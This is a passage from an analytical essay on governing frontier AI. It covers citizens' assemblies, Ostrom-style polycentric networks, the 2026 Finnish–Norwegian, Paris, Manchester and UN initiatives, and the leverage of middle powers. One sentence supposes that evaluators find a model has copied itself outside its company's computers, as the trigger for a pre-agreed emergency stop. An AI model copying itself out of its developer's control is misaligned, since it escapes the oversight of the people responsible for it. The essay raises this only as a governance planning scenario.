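The August plan also makes it harder for the final assembly to be independent. The first tier depends on OpenAI, Google, Meta and similar companies, and the last depends on the United Nations, where governments decide. Landemore recognises the risk from the companies and hopes the United Nations would stop them from owning the process. It is less clear who would protect the assembly from powerful member states. The United States and China can each veto Security Council decisions, though they could not veto those of a citizens' assembly.

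A fair lottery would distribute seats very differently from how power over AI is distributed today. In an assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population, about 180 members would come from India, 170 from China and 42 from the United States. MacAskill's joint project would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity. An American government that thought even that too little would be very unlikely to obey an assembly in which Americans held 4 per cent of the seats.

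A global citizens' assembly on climate change met online in 2021. Organisers chose 100 places at random, giving more populous areas a higher chance of selection, and local partners recruited a member near each. The members presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference. A larger successor on climate and food had just completed its international sessions in March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Davies (2026), in *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*, describes a July workshop in Geneva on linking it to the UN's dialogue on AI and to the AI summit due there in 2027.

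### What AI companies did with public advice

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers looked for statements that groups with different voting patterns all supported, and turned these into a "public constitution". Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

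The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but the model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment with a small model, and the researchers had to edit the statements to make them usable for training. Participants also voted without discussing the statements, so the experiment was closer to an elaborate survey than a citizens' assembly.

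Little of it reached Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the project, about respecting the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, which shows how fast a consultation can now be. But Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from Claude and a few outside experts.

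OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks its results fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI compared its written rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people and changed some of the rules. Meta held the largest trial in which participants discussed the questions with each other, bringing together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, considered questions about chatbots, including how open they should be with users and how long they should keep data.

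These trials show that companies can consult people in many countries quickly and at a reasonable cost. But the companies chose the questions and kept the right to ignore the answers. They asked how chatbots and virtual worlds should behave, but not whether to slow the development of more powerful AI.

### When governments act on the advice

Taiwan's deliberation on online fraud is the best example of an assembly influencing technology law. Criminals were using AI to impersonate public figures such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang in advertisements that cost people millions of dollars. Tang said that people polled individually wanted the government to avoid censorship (SayIt, 2026), so Taiwan's digital ministry asked people to work out an answer together.

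According to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador*, the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery chose 447 who matched Taiwan's population. They met in 44 video rooms of about ten people each, and 85 per cent of them supported three measures:

- Platforms should label advertisements that nobody has signed as probable scams.
- Platforms should be liable for losses from deepfake advertisements that users did not ask for.
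- The government should slow down the services of platforms that do not comply.

This was a clever answer to the worry about censorship, because officials would regulate advertisers and platforms without judging opinions. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties in July 2024, about four months after the deliberation. Tang reports that impersonation advertisements had fallen by 2025. But Tang ran the ministry responsible, and it is hard to know how much of the fall came from the assembly's ideas because Taiwan was also fighting fraud in other ways.

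The conditions were also unusually favourable. The ministry that asked the question wanted to act, almost nobody defends scams, and large foreign platforms bore much of the cost. A decision to slow frontier AI would set back some of the richest companies in the world and governments that consider their AI lead vital.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate shows that a government may reject some of an assembly's advice when it is harder to follow. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. They made 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on large dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

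The government and parliament weakened other proposals. The members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. The members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. They had formed an association to press for their ideas, so a loss of interest among members does not fully explain the disappointing result.

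Ireland has had more success. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended allowing abortion, which the constitution almost completely prohibited. Parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the prohibition. But in 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes based on a later assembly's recommendations, after the government altered the wording. Both assemblies were advisory, and voters made the final decision by referendum.

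These cases are much stronger evidence that ordinary people can deliberate well than that governments or voters will follow their advice. Governments or voters acted on the advice when they already wanted to do something similar or when the assembly persuaded them. No assembly has forced a government to give up what it considered a major strategic advantage.

### No power to enforce

Landemore concedes that many countries that signed the Universal Declaration violate it every day, but she argues that even a weak norm gives a coalition something definite to coordinate around. This argument is reasonable in a stag hunt, where players need to trust each other and agree on what counts as restraint. If 30 governments disagreed about whether to limit compute, self-improvement or releases, the assembly's choice could give them a common starting point.

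The penalties she suggests are less convincing. Exclusion from chip deals would hurt most countries, but it would hardly work against the United States, because the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips. Other countries could withhold chip-making equipment, as MacAskill imagines, but that is the kind of coercion Landemore and Tang hope to avoid.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning that online participation may produce engagement without influence unless institutions commit to using it. Before the assembly met, a government could promise, for instance, to put the recommendations to a vote in parliament within 90 days and to publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. Companies could write a similar promise into their safety policies. These promises would not guarantee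 that the recommendations were followed, but they would make ignoring the assembly more embarrassing.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too much on random selection and deliberation, the methods a citizens' assembly uses. It recommends paying more attention to lasting groups of citizens and how they shape collective behaviour. Trade unions, parties and protest movements can keep up pressure for years and threaten to remove politicians, which a temporary assembly can't do. An assembly would probably need such groups as allies, although their involvement could make it look less neutral.

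### Whether an assembly could keep up

The French convention took almost nine months, including a delay for Covid, and the climate law followed more than a year later. A global assembly would also need interpreters, reliable internet connections and recruiters in many countries. In March 2025, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson) reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly, which would deal with climate first. Its international sessions ended about a year later. A comparable assembly on AI that began in early 2027 might report in 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers.

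AI can speed up some of this work. In Taiwan, AI software helped facilitate the discussions and summarise the proposals. Tang says the summary, which would usually take days, was ready the same day (SayIt). But recruiting people whom the world will accept as representative takes months, and so does giving them time to learn.

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, partly because sharing the details with so many people could create new dangers. Emergency responses are another problem because they often have to be fast but also need democratic authority.

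An assembly could deal with this by setting rules before an emergency. In March, for example, its members might decide that a company must stop a training run if evaluators find that the model has copied itself outside the company's computers. If evaluators found this in June, they could apply the rule within hours. They would already have the assembly's authority to act, though its members might not have foreseen the particular danger.

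An assembly held too early could lock in the wrong priorities. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an early assembly on AI to a climate assembly in the early 1970s. Its members might have treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a problem for later, and governments could have cited that conclusion for decades. Landemore's plan reduces this risk by letting each tier replace the last. A permanent assembly with new members every year could reduce it further.

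### Participation from China

Beijing would not find an assembly credible if it excluded Chinese citizens. But if Beijing helped to recruit them, Washington would suspect that it had chosen loyal members or told them how to vote. Even Chinese members recruited by independent organisers might fear punishment at home for criticising their government.

The 2021 climate assembly included Chinese members, so Chinese people can take part when the subject is not too sensitive. Secret ballots would protect members better than public votes, and organisers could test whether the main conclusions still held without the votes from any one country. Neither step would help if the Chinese government refused to let people join. Tang's involvement might also be a problem, because Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory.

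Supporters could begin without China and aim to influence democratic governments. That would be easier, but it would mainly address the race between companies. In the example above, the American company would still race, because Chinese restraint would be no more likely than before.

### Experts, organisers and AI models

Members who know little about AI will depend on the speakers they hear, so whoever chooses the speakers can influence the outcome. A researcher who expects disaster within three years and one who expects slow adoption would give them very different ideas of what a safe pace is. Organisers can invite both, publish the briefing material and let members call their own witnesses, but they still have to decide which views are serious enough to include. The wording of the question can also influence the outcome. Asking "How should governments slow AI down?" instead of "How fast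 should AI advance?" presupposes that AI should be slowed.

AI facilitators could add a less visible bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any of the societies. Such a model could drop minority views from its summary of the discussion without anyone noticing. Landemore would use several models and have humans check the results. The organisers could also publish the original statements, with names removed, so that outsiders could write their own summaries.

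An assembly with real influence over companies worth more than a trillion dollars would also attract lobbying, and perhaps spying and bribery. Because members are chosen at random, nobody can know in advance whom to influence, and short terms limit how much anyone could gain by influencing one member. The permanent staff who set the agenda would be better targets.

### Whether the public would choose a slower pace

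Hendrix reviews five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Several pollsters found similar overall results despite wording their questions differently, though Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

These answers don't show what people would decide after hearing about the drawbacks, such as delayed medical treatments or a smaller lead over China. Polls give only a broad idea of how the public may judge particular proposals, as Frazier notes when introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026).

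They also come from one country, whose citizens would have about 4 per cent of the seats in a global assembly. People elsewhere are often more optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, AI safety probably would not come up in most countries' assemblies unless organisers raised it. Members from poorer countries might care less about losing control of AI than about getting access to it or who owns their data.

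The most likely answer might therefore be to set different paces for different kinds of AI. Tang told Japanese television in September that translation and other applications known to be safe should keep accelerating, while compute meant for the least understood systems should go to safer uses (SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026)). An assembly could reach a similar position, but it would have to be free to reject it. If its members decided that AI should advance at its present speed or faster, companies could cite that decision as humanity's approval for continuing the race.

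## Networks of institutions and coalitions of smaller states

A global citizens' assembly would speak for humanity, so a single mistaken verdict could do a lot of damage. Supporters of polycentric governance would spread that risk across many overlapping bodies, none of which has final authority. In late 2026, governments outside the United States and China began to issue joint demands about frontier AI. These demands could support such a network, though some of the governments also want to explore a new central institution.

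### Ostrom's groundwater case

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, studied how people manage shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and groundwater. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had avoided ruining these resources by making their own rules, as well as some that had failed. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless a government controlled it or someone divided it into private property.

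One of her cases works much like a race. The West Basin is a natural underground reservoir beneath the coast of Los Angeles County. By the 1940s hundreds of cities, companies and landowners were pumping water out faster than nature replaced it, and seawater was seeping in. Anyone who cut back alone would have had to buy expensive imported water while the others went on pumping. The users solved the problem in stages:

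1. In 1945 some of the largest users sued the rest. The court ordered a study of the basin, which gave everyone the same facts about who was pumping how much.
2. The users negotiated a limit through a voluntary association. Their 1955 agreement took effect only once the holders of 80 per cent of the water rights had signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone.
3. A neutral "watermaster" measured each user's pumping and published the figures every year.
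4. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign. The court bound it anyway in a final judgment in 1961, and Hawthorne lost its appeal.
5. Other public agencies imported water, charged users for refilling the basin and injected fresh water along the coast to keep the sea out.

No single agency ran the basin. Ostrom compared cases like this one with failures and identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet. It is clear who may use the resource, the rules suit local circumstances, and users can help to change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and rise with repeated breaches, and disputes are cheap to settle. Governments accept the users' right to organise, and large systems have several layers, with local bodies inside wider ones.

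Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, because so few companies can train the strongest models. It is a harder case than West Basin in other ways. The pumpers stood to lose their own wells, whereas AI companies may endanger billions of people who have no part in their decisions. The West Basin lawsuit took 16 years to reach a final judgment. The network there was also backed by a court that could bind Hawthorne, while no court has authority over both the United States and China.

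Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, recommend a polycentric system for AI with checks and balances like those of a federal constitution. They would divide power among people, states, companies and AI systems. They count AI systems as a fourth kind of actor because these systems already screen job applicants and influence loan approvals. They acknowledge that their mechanisms presuppose a liberal democracy with a market economy, and they leave authoritarian states for separate study, which is a large omission because the AI race includes China.

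### Komaitis's internet-style network

The best-developed recent argument for a network uses the internet as its example. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) responded in October to a call by Finland and Norway for stronger controls on frontier AI. He considers the call's demands for testing and incident reports essential, but he is wary of its suggestion that states explore a new international institution.

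Komaitis worries that governments will depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He proposes building expertise in many places and then connecting it, as internet engineers did after the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disrupted much of the internet in 1988. The response to the worm was uncoordinated, so a coordination centre was created soon afterwards, but it never became a global authority. Countries, companies and universities set up their own emergency teams, and in 1990 some of these teams formed an association called FIRST to share what they learned.

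Komaitis doesn't want to copy the internet's institutions, and he accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. The pairings in this table are therefore approximate.

| Internet body | Its work | Similar work in an AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Writes the technical standards that let networks exchange data | Common testing standards, so that results from London and Nairobi are comparable |
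| Regional Internet Registries | Manage internet addresses in their regions | Regional centres that test models in local languages and conditions |
| ICANN | Coordinates domain names and other identifiers | Accreditation of institutes secure enough to handle frontier models |
| Emergency response teams | Deal with attacks on particular networks | National institutes that investigate AI incidents |
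| FIRST | Helps these teams to share information | Exchange of incident reports, methods and newly discovered flaws |

Several governments already have AI safety or security institutes, so the network could build on these. A country would not need its own frontier laboratory to contribute. For example, a researcher in Nairobi might notice a model mishandling a local language where an evaluator in Silicon Valley would not. Komaitis also thinks this kind of expertise gives a country more control over AI in practice than trying to build every component at home.

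### Where the analogy breaks down

Companies mostly follow internet standards without any threat of punishment, because a company that invents its own system of addresses cuts itself off from everyone else. Limits on AI create the opposite incentive, because a company that secretly ignores a 90-day waiting period keeps all its customers and may gain up to 90 days on its rivals.

Institutions may not follow a shared recommendation when most of the benefit goes to others. In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force recommended that networks block outgoing traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to overwhelm websites. Each network pays for its own filter, but the filter mostly protects other people. More than 25 years later, many networks still don't use one.

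Internet bodies are also reluctant to punish anyone. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains, and ICANN refused because it saw its job as keeping the internet working for everyone. This reluctance makes ICANN hard to use against an opponent, but a network of institutions governing AI that was equally reluctant could not stop a company from breaking a limit.

The analogy works better where AI companies would benefit from common rules. Suppose 20 countries each require their own safety test, and each test costs a developer $2 million. The developer would pay $40 million in total, or $2 million if the countries accepted each other's results. It would therefore have a good reason to help the institutes agree on a standard, but saving $38 million would not persuade it to accept a delay that costs $1 billion.

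A network like the one Komaitis describes could produce trustworthy evidence about whether a model is dangerous without giving anyone much power, but some government would still have to act on that evidence. Even the internet had some government oversight, since ICANN managed its system of identifiers under contract to the United States until 2016.

### Four initiatives by states

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September. The first signatories represented 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the European Commission. By mid-October more than 30 countries had joined, according to Komaitis. They want to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification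 and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability, which they have not specified.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. Unlike the Finnish–Norwegian call, it has companies among its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says more could join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. The Canadian version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

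The firmest promise in the Paris Call is that developers will install mechanisms to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because a company can do dangerous things with a model it never releases. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices, so a company could argue that its current practices are enough.

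Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The signatories set no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The other two initiatives are still proposals. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants to reach agreement on it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The AI Security Institute will publish suggested international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but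 *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that the timetable could change dramatically.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar appeal in Barbados on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he raised the subject again at the Security Council the next day and asked states to use two new UN bodies: a dialogue in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that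 gives them all the same evidence. The panel could help states deal with AI in the way the court's study helped the users of the West Basin.

| Initiative | Support | Main duties | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, over 30 countries by October | Tests before release, outside evaluation, shared incident reports | None | None |
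| Paris Call | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch list | Comparable evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, alerts, safe channels for whistleblowers | None | None of its own; relies on national authorities |
| Manchester Compact | Britain's proposal, no signatories yet | Human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | During Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Not specified |
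| UN framework | The secretary-general's proposal, no signatories yet | Common baselines, shared ways to evaluate and verify risks, independent oversight | About November 2027 | Not specified |

The four initiatives overlap a good deal. All of them include independent evaluation and openness about incidents, and five of the nine countries on the Dutch list had already signed the Finnish–Norwegian call when the list appeared. A network of institutes could begin this work without waiting for a treaty. But nobody has agreed to a penalty for breaking a promise, or to any limit on how capable AI may become.

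The proposals that could include the United States and China are also the easiest to block. Both countries belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could stop the Manchester Compact or insist on vague wording. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, five weeks after his appeal, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet his deadline.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts the UN secretary-general's appeal with self-regulation under the White House Accord, which the American government can influence without sharing control with other states.

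### China's "third road" debate

*如何看待AI治理“第三条道路”的探索* (2026), an October article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times on how to view the search for a "third road" in AI governance, discusses both the Finnish–Norwegian call and the voluntary AI guides of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The article takes the phrase from a piece by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. "Third road" here refers to regional cooperation by countries that don't want to leave AI governance to the United States and China, so it differs from Schmachtenberger's third attractor.

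The author is a deputy director of American studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank that foreign experts associate with China's Ministry of State Security. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group. The article is best read as a well-connected researcher's opinion that the Party was content to publish. It does not commit the government to anything, and it is not good evidence of what smaller states want.

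The author supports regional cooperation, within limits. Countries could share the cost of safety evaluations and investigate cross-border fraud together. No single police force could follow the whole case if a criminal made a deepfake in one country, published it in a second and moved the money to a third. But the author calls the third road a supplement to the "main line", and thinks it will do best if rivalry between the United States and China eases. On this view, smaller states would take part in global governance without constraining either superpower.

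The article also serves Chinese commercial interests. The author criticises the United States for offering partners a complete package of hardware, models and standards on condition that they obey American export controls, and suggests that combining American chips with Chinese open models might be more efficient. A country could reasonably want that option, but it would still depend on both superpowers and would inherit the risks of open-weight models described earlier.

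The warning about fragmentation deserves more attention. Regional governance can prevent one large centre of control, but it can also create smaller ones. If a region's rules are too strict, or a powerful member writes them to suit itself, they could shut out poorer countries.

### What middle powers can withhold

Middle powers, states other than the United States and China with significant economic or diplomatic influence, control several things that AI companies need. The most important is chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use.

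The Netherlands has already used this power under American pressure, keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Using it against the United States would be much harder, because the machines contain American parts and Washington could retaliate. An embargo would also work slowly, because it would limit the supply of new chips while existing data centres kept running.

States can get faster results by using access to their customers as leverage. If a safety rule would cost a company 5 per cent of its worldwide profits, a country that provides 2 per cent of those profits can't make it comply, because leaving would be cheaper, but a group of countries that provides 20 per cent can. The European Union's AI Act is already a binding law of this kind. It lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, a stronger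 penalty than anything in the four initiatives.

A company may be able to avoid one market's rules without changing what it does elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU because it considered the regulations too unpredictable. Controlling market access also gives governments little influence over a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

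Data centre sites and talent give smaller states less bargaining power. Norway has plentiful hydroelectricity, and the United Arab Emirates has the money and energy for very large data centres. Either could demand inspections in return for land and electricity, but an AI company could then build elsewhere. Skilled people can leave too. They may be most useful as evaluators, and Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

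### What they lack

Middle powers have few frontier models and little compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in a large sample of AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for all other countries. Poorer countries have even less. At the Barbados summit, participants suggested that governments, companies and charities pay for regional pools of AI chips. These would help countries use and test AI, but would give them little power over its leading developers.

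In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals lose access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026). The order showed how exposed other countries are to American decisions. An institute in London or Nairobi cannot evaluate a model it is not allowed to use, so such an order could disable much of Komaitis's network unless the institutes had a legal right to access that did not depend on the US government's goodwill.

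Europeans disagree about how to respond. A memo presented by Uppsala University (2026) argues that mid-sized "bridge powers" will depend on foreign systems or fall behind unless they pool their compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. This might give them more influence, but it would add another competitor to the race. Jo Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, thinks the attempt would instead make Europe more dependent on the United States, because it would have to buy American chips to catch up. He wants middle powers to concentrate on useful applications, for which older or smaller models are usually good enough.

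In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, takes a position between these two. She compares computing capacity to emergency supplies, which a country needs so that others cannot limit its choices in a crisis, and says this has nothing to do with a race for frontier AI. That seems the most consistent policy for a country that also wants the race to slow. It would protect hospitals and ministries from a sudden loss of access, but it would not help Finland restrain anyone else.

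### Rules without the United States and China

All these coalitions lack the countries most able to cause a catastrophe, which is the obvious objection to them. Supporters can point to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which Canada, Norway and other mostly smaller states promoted without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined, and legal trade in the weapons almost stopped.

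The landmine treaty's later history is less encouraging. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of its neighbours decided to leave the treaty, which Russia had never joined. Finland, which helped to lead the 2026 call on AI, felt threatened by Russia and completed its withdrawal in January of that year. Members of an AI agreement among middle powers could also leave if they felt threatened by a state outside it, although most of them have no frontier programme to restart.

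American companies can also accept duties that their government rejects, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris. If enough countries required the same tests, a company might find it easiest to run them on every model. No Chinese developer signed in Paris, so the coalitions cannot replace an agreement between the United States and China on their AI race, though they can supply standards and neutral evaluators for a later one.

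Companies might also move to whichever country has the weakest rules, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that industry already warns governments of this. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, recommend deliberate overlap between countries' rules, partly to make such moves pointless. They cite collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and over 1,400 international AI-related standards, and say that firms no longer know which to follow. This confusion is real, although Google's charitable arm paid for the report and large companies have an interest in simpler rules.

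International tax law offers a way to discourage AI developers from moving to countries with looser rules. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent. If one country charges a multinational less, others can collect the difference, so the company gains nothing from the lower rate. But after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating countries exempted American multinationals from the main parts of the scheme in January 2026. An AI coalition could similarly refuse any model that had not passed its common tests, wherever the developer was based, but even well-designed rules that stop small countries from undercutting the rest can fail against a superpower.

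### Gaps, delays and crises

When many bodies share a task, each may assume that another is doing it. A company in California might train a model, run it in Norway and sell it in Kenya, where it causes harm that none of the three countries' institutes had tested for. Supporters of such networks usually reply that overlapping bodies catch each other's mistakes. If three institutes each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

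This protection depends on the institutes testing in different ways. If they all run the same test, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance of failure could stay close to 30 per cent. Common standards make results comparable and save companies money, but they remove some of the variety that makes a network safer. The institutes could agree on a minimum set of shared tests and each add its own.

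Reaching agreement also takes time. The UN and British proposals aim for 2027, which may be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right. A coalition can move faster than the whole world by starting with willing members, and the West Basin's 80 per cent rule could reassure governments that fear acting alone. They might promise to enforce a limit once countries with 80 per cent of the world's AI compute had joined. On Epoch AI's figures, a coalition could reach that threshold without China but not without the United States.

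Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. Some of the history supports this. The Morris worm led to the creation of emergency response teams, and Burnham's appeal followed a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that the government suspects involved AI.

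Waiting for a crisis would still be a poor plan, because a frightened public might accept sweeping powers for a single agency. If standards, trained evaluators and agreed ways to share warnings were already in place, leaders would have a less centralised option. These preparations would not help if the crisis caused irreversible damage.

### How much a network lowers the risk of lock-in

The best argument for a network is that nobody can capture all of it at once. If the government of one country corrupted its AI institute, the others could publish different results. Countries could also try different rules and copy the ones that worked. Under MacAskill's joint project or a single international agency, there might be no independent body with the access or power to correct a bad decision.

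The features that make a network hard to capture also make it weak, because a country that can reject another body's orders can also reject a necessary limit. A network is therefore a better choice for someone who expects AI to advance gradually, with time to notice mistakes, than for someone who thinks a single unchecked project could end in catastrophe within a few years. A network also does not prevent a few companies from gaining control. Two or three developers could become more powerful than any of the governments that fund the public institutes, even if dozens of those institutes published excellent reports.

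Decentralised systems can also lock in bad rules. In the 1990s the IETF designed a new system of internet addresses because the old one was going to run out of addresses, yet much of the world's traffic still uses the old system. Changing it requires millions of separate decisions, and a weak AI test could last for the same reason once many countries had written it into law. MacAskill's idea of regular reauthorisation could help here too, if a test designed for the models of 2026 lapsed unless the institutes renewed it.
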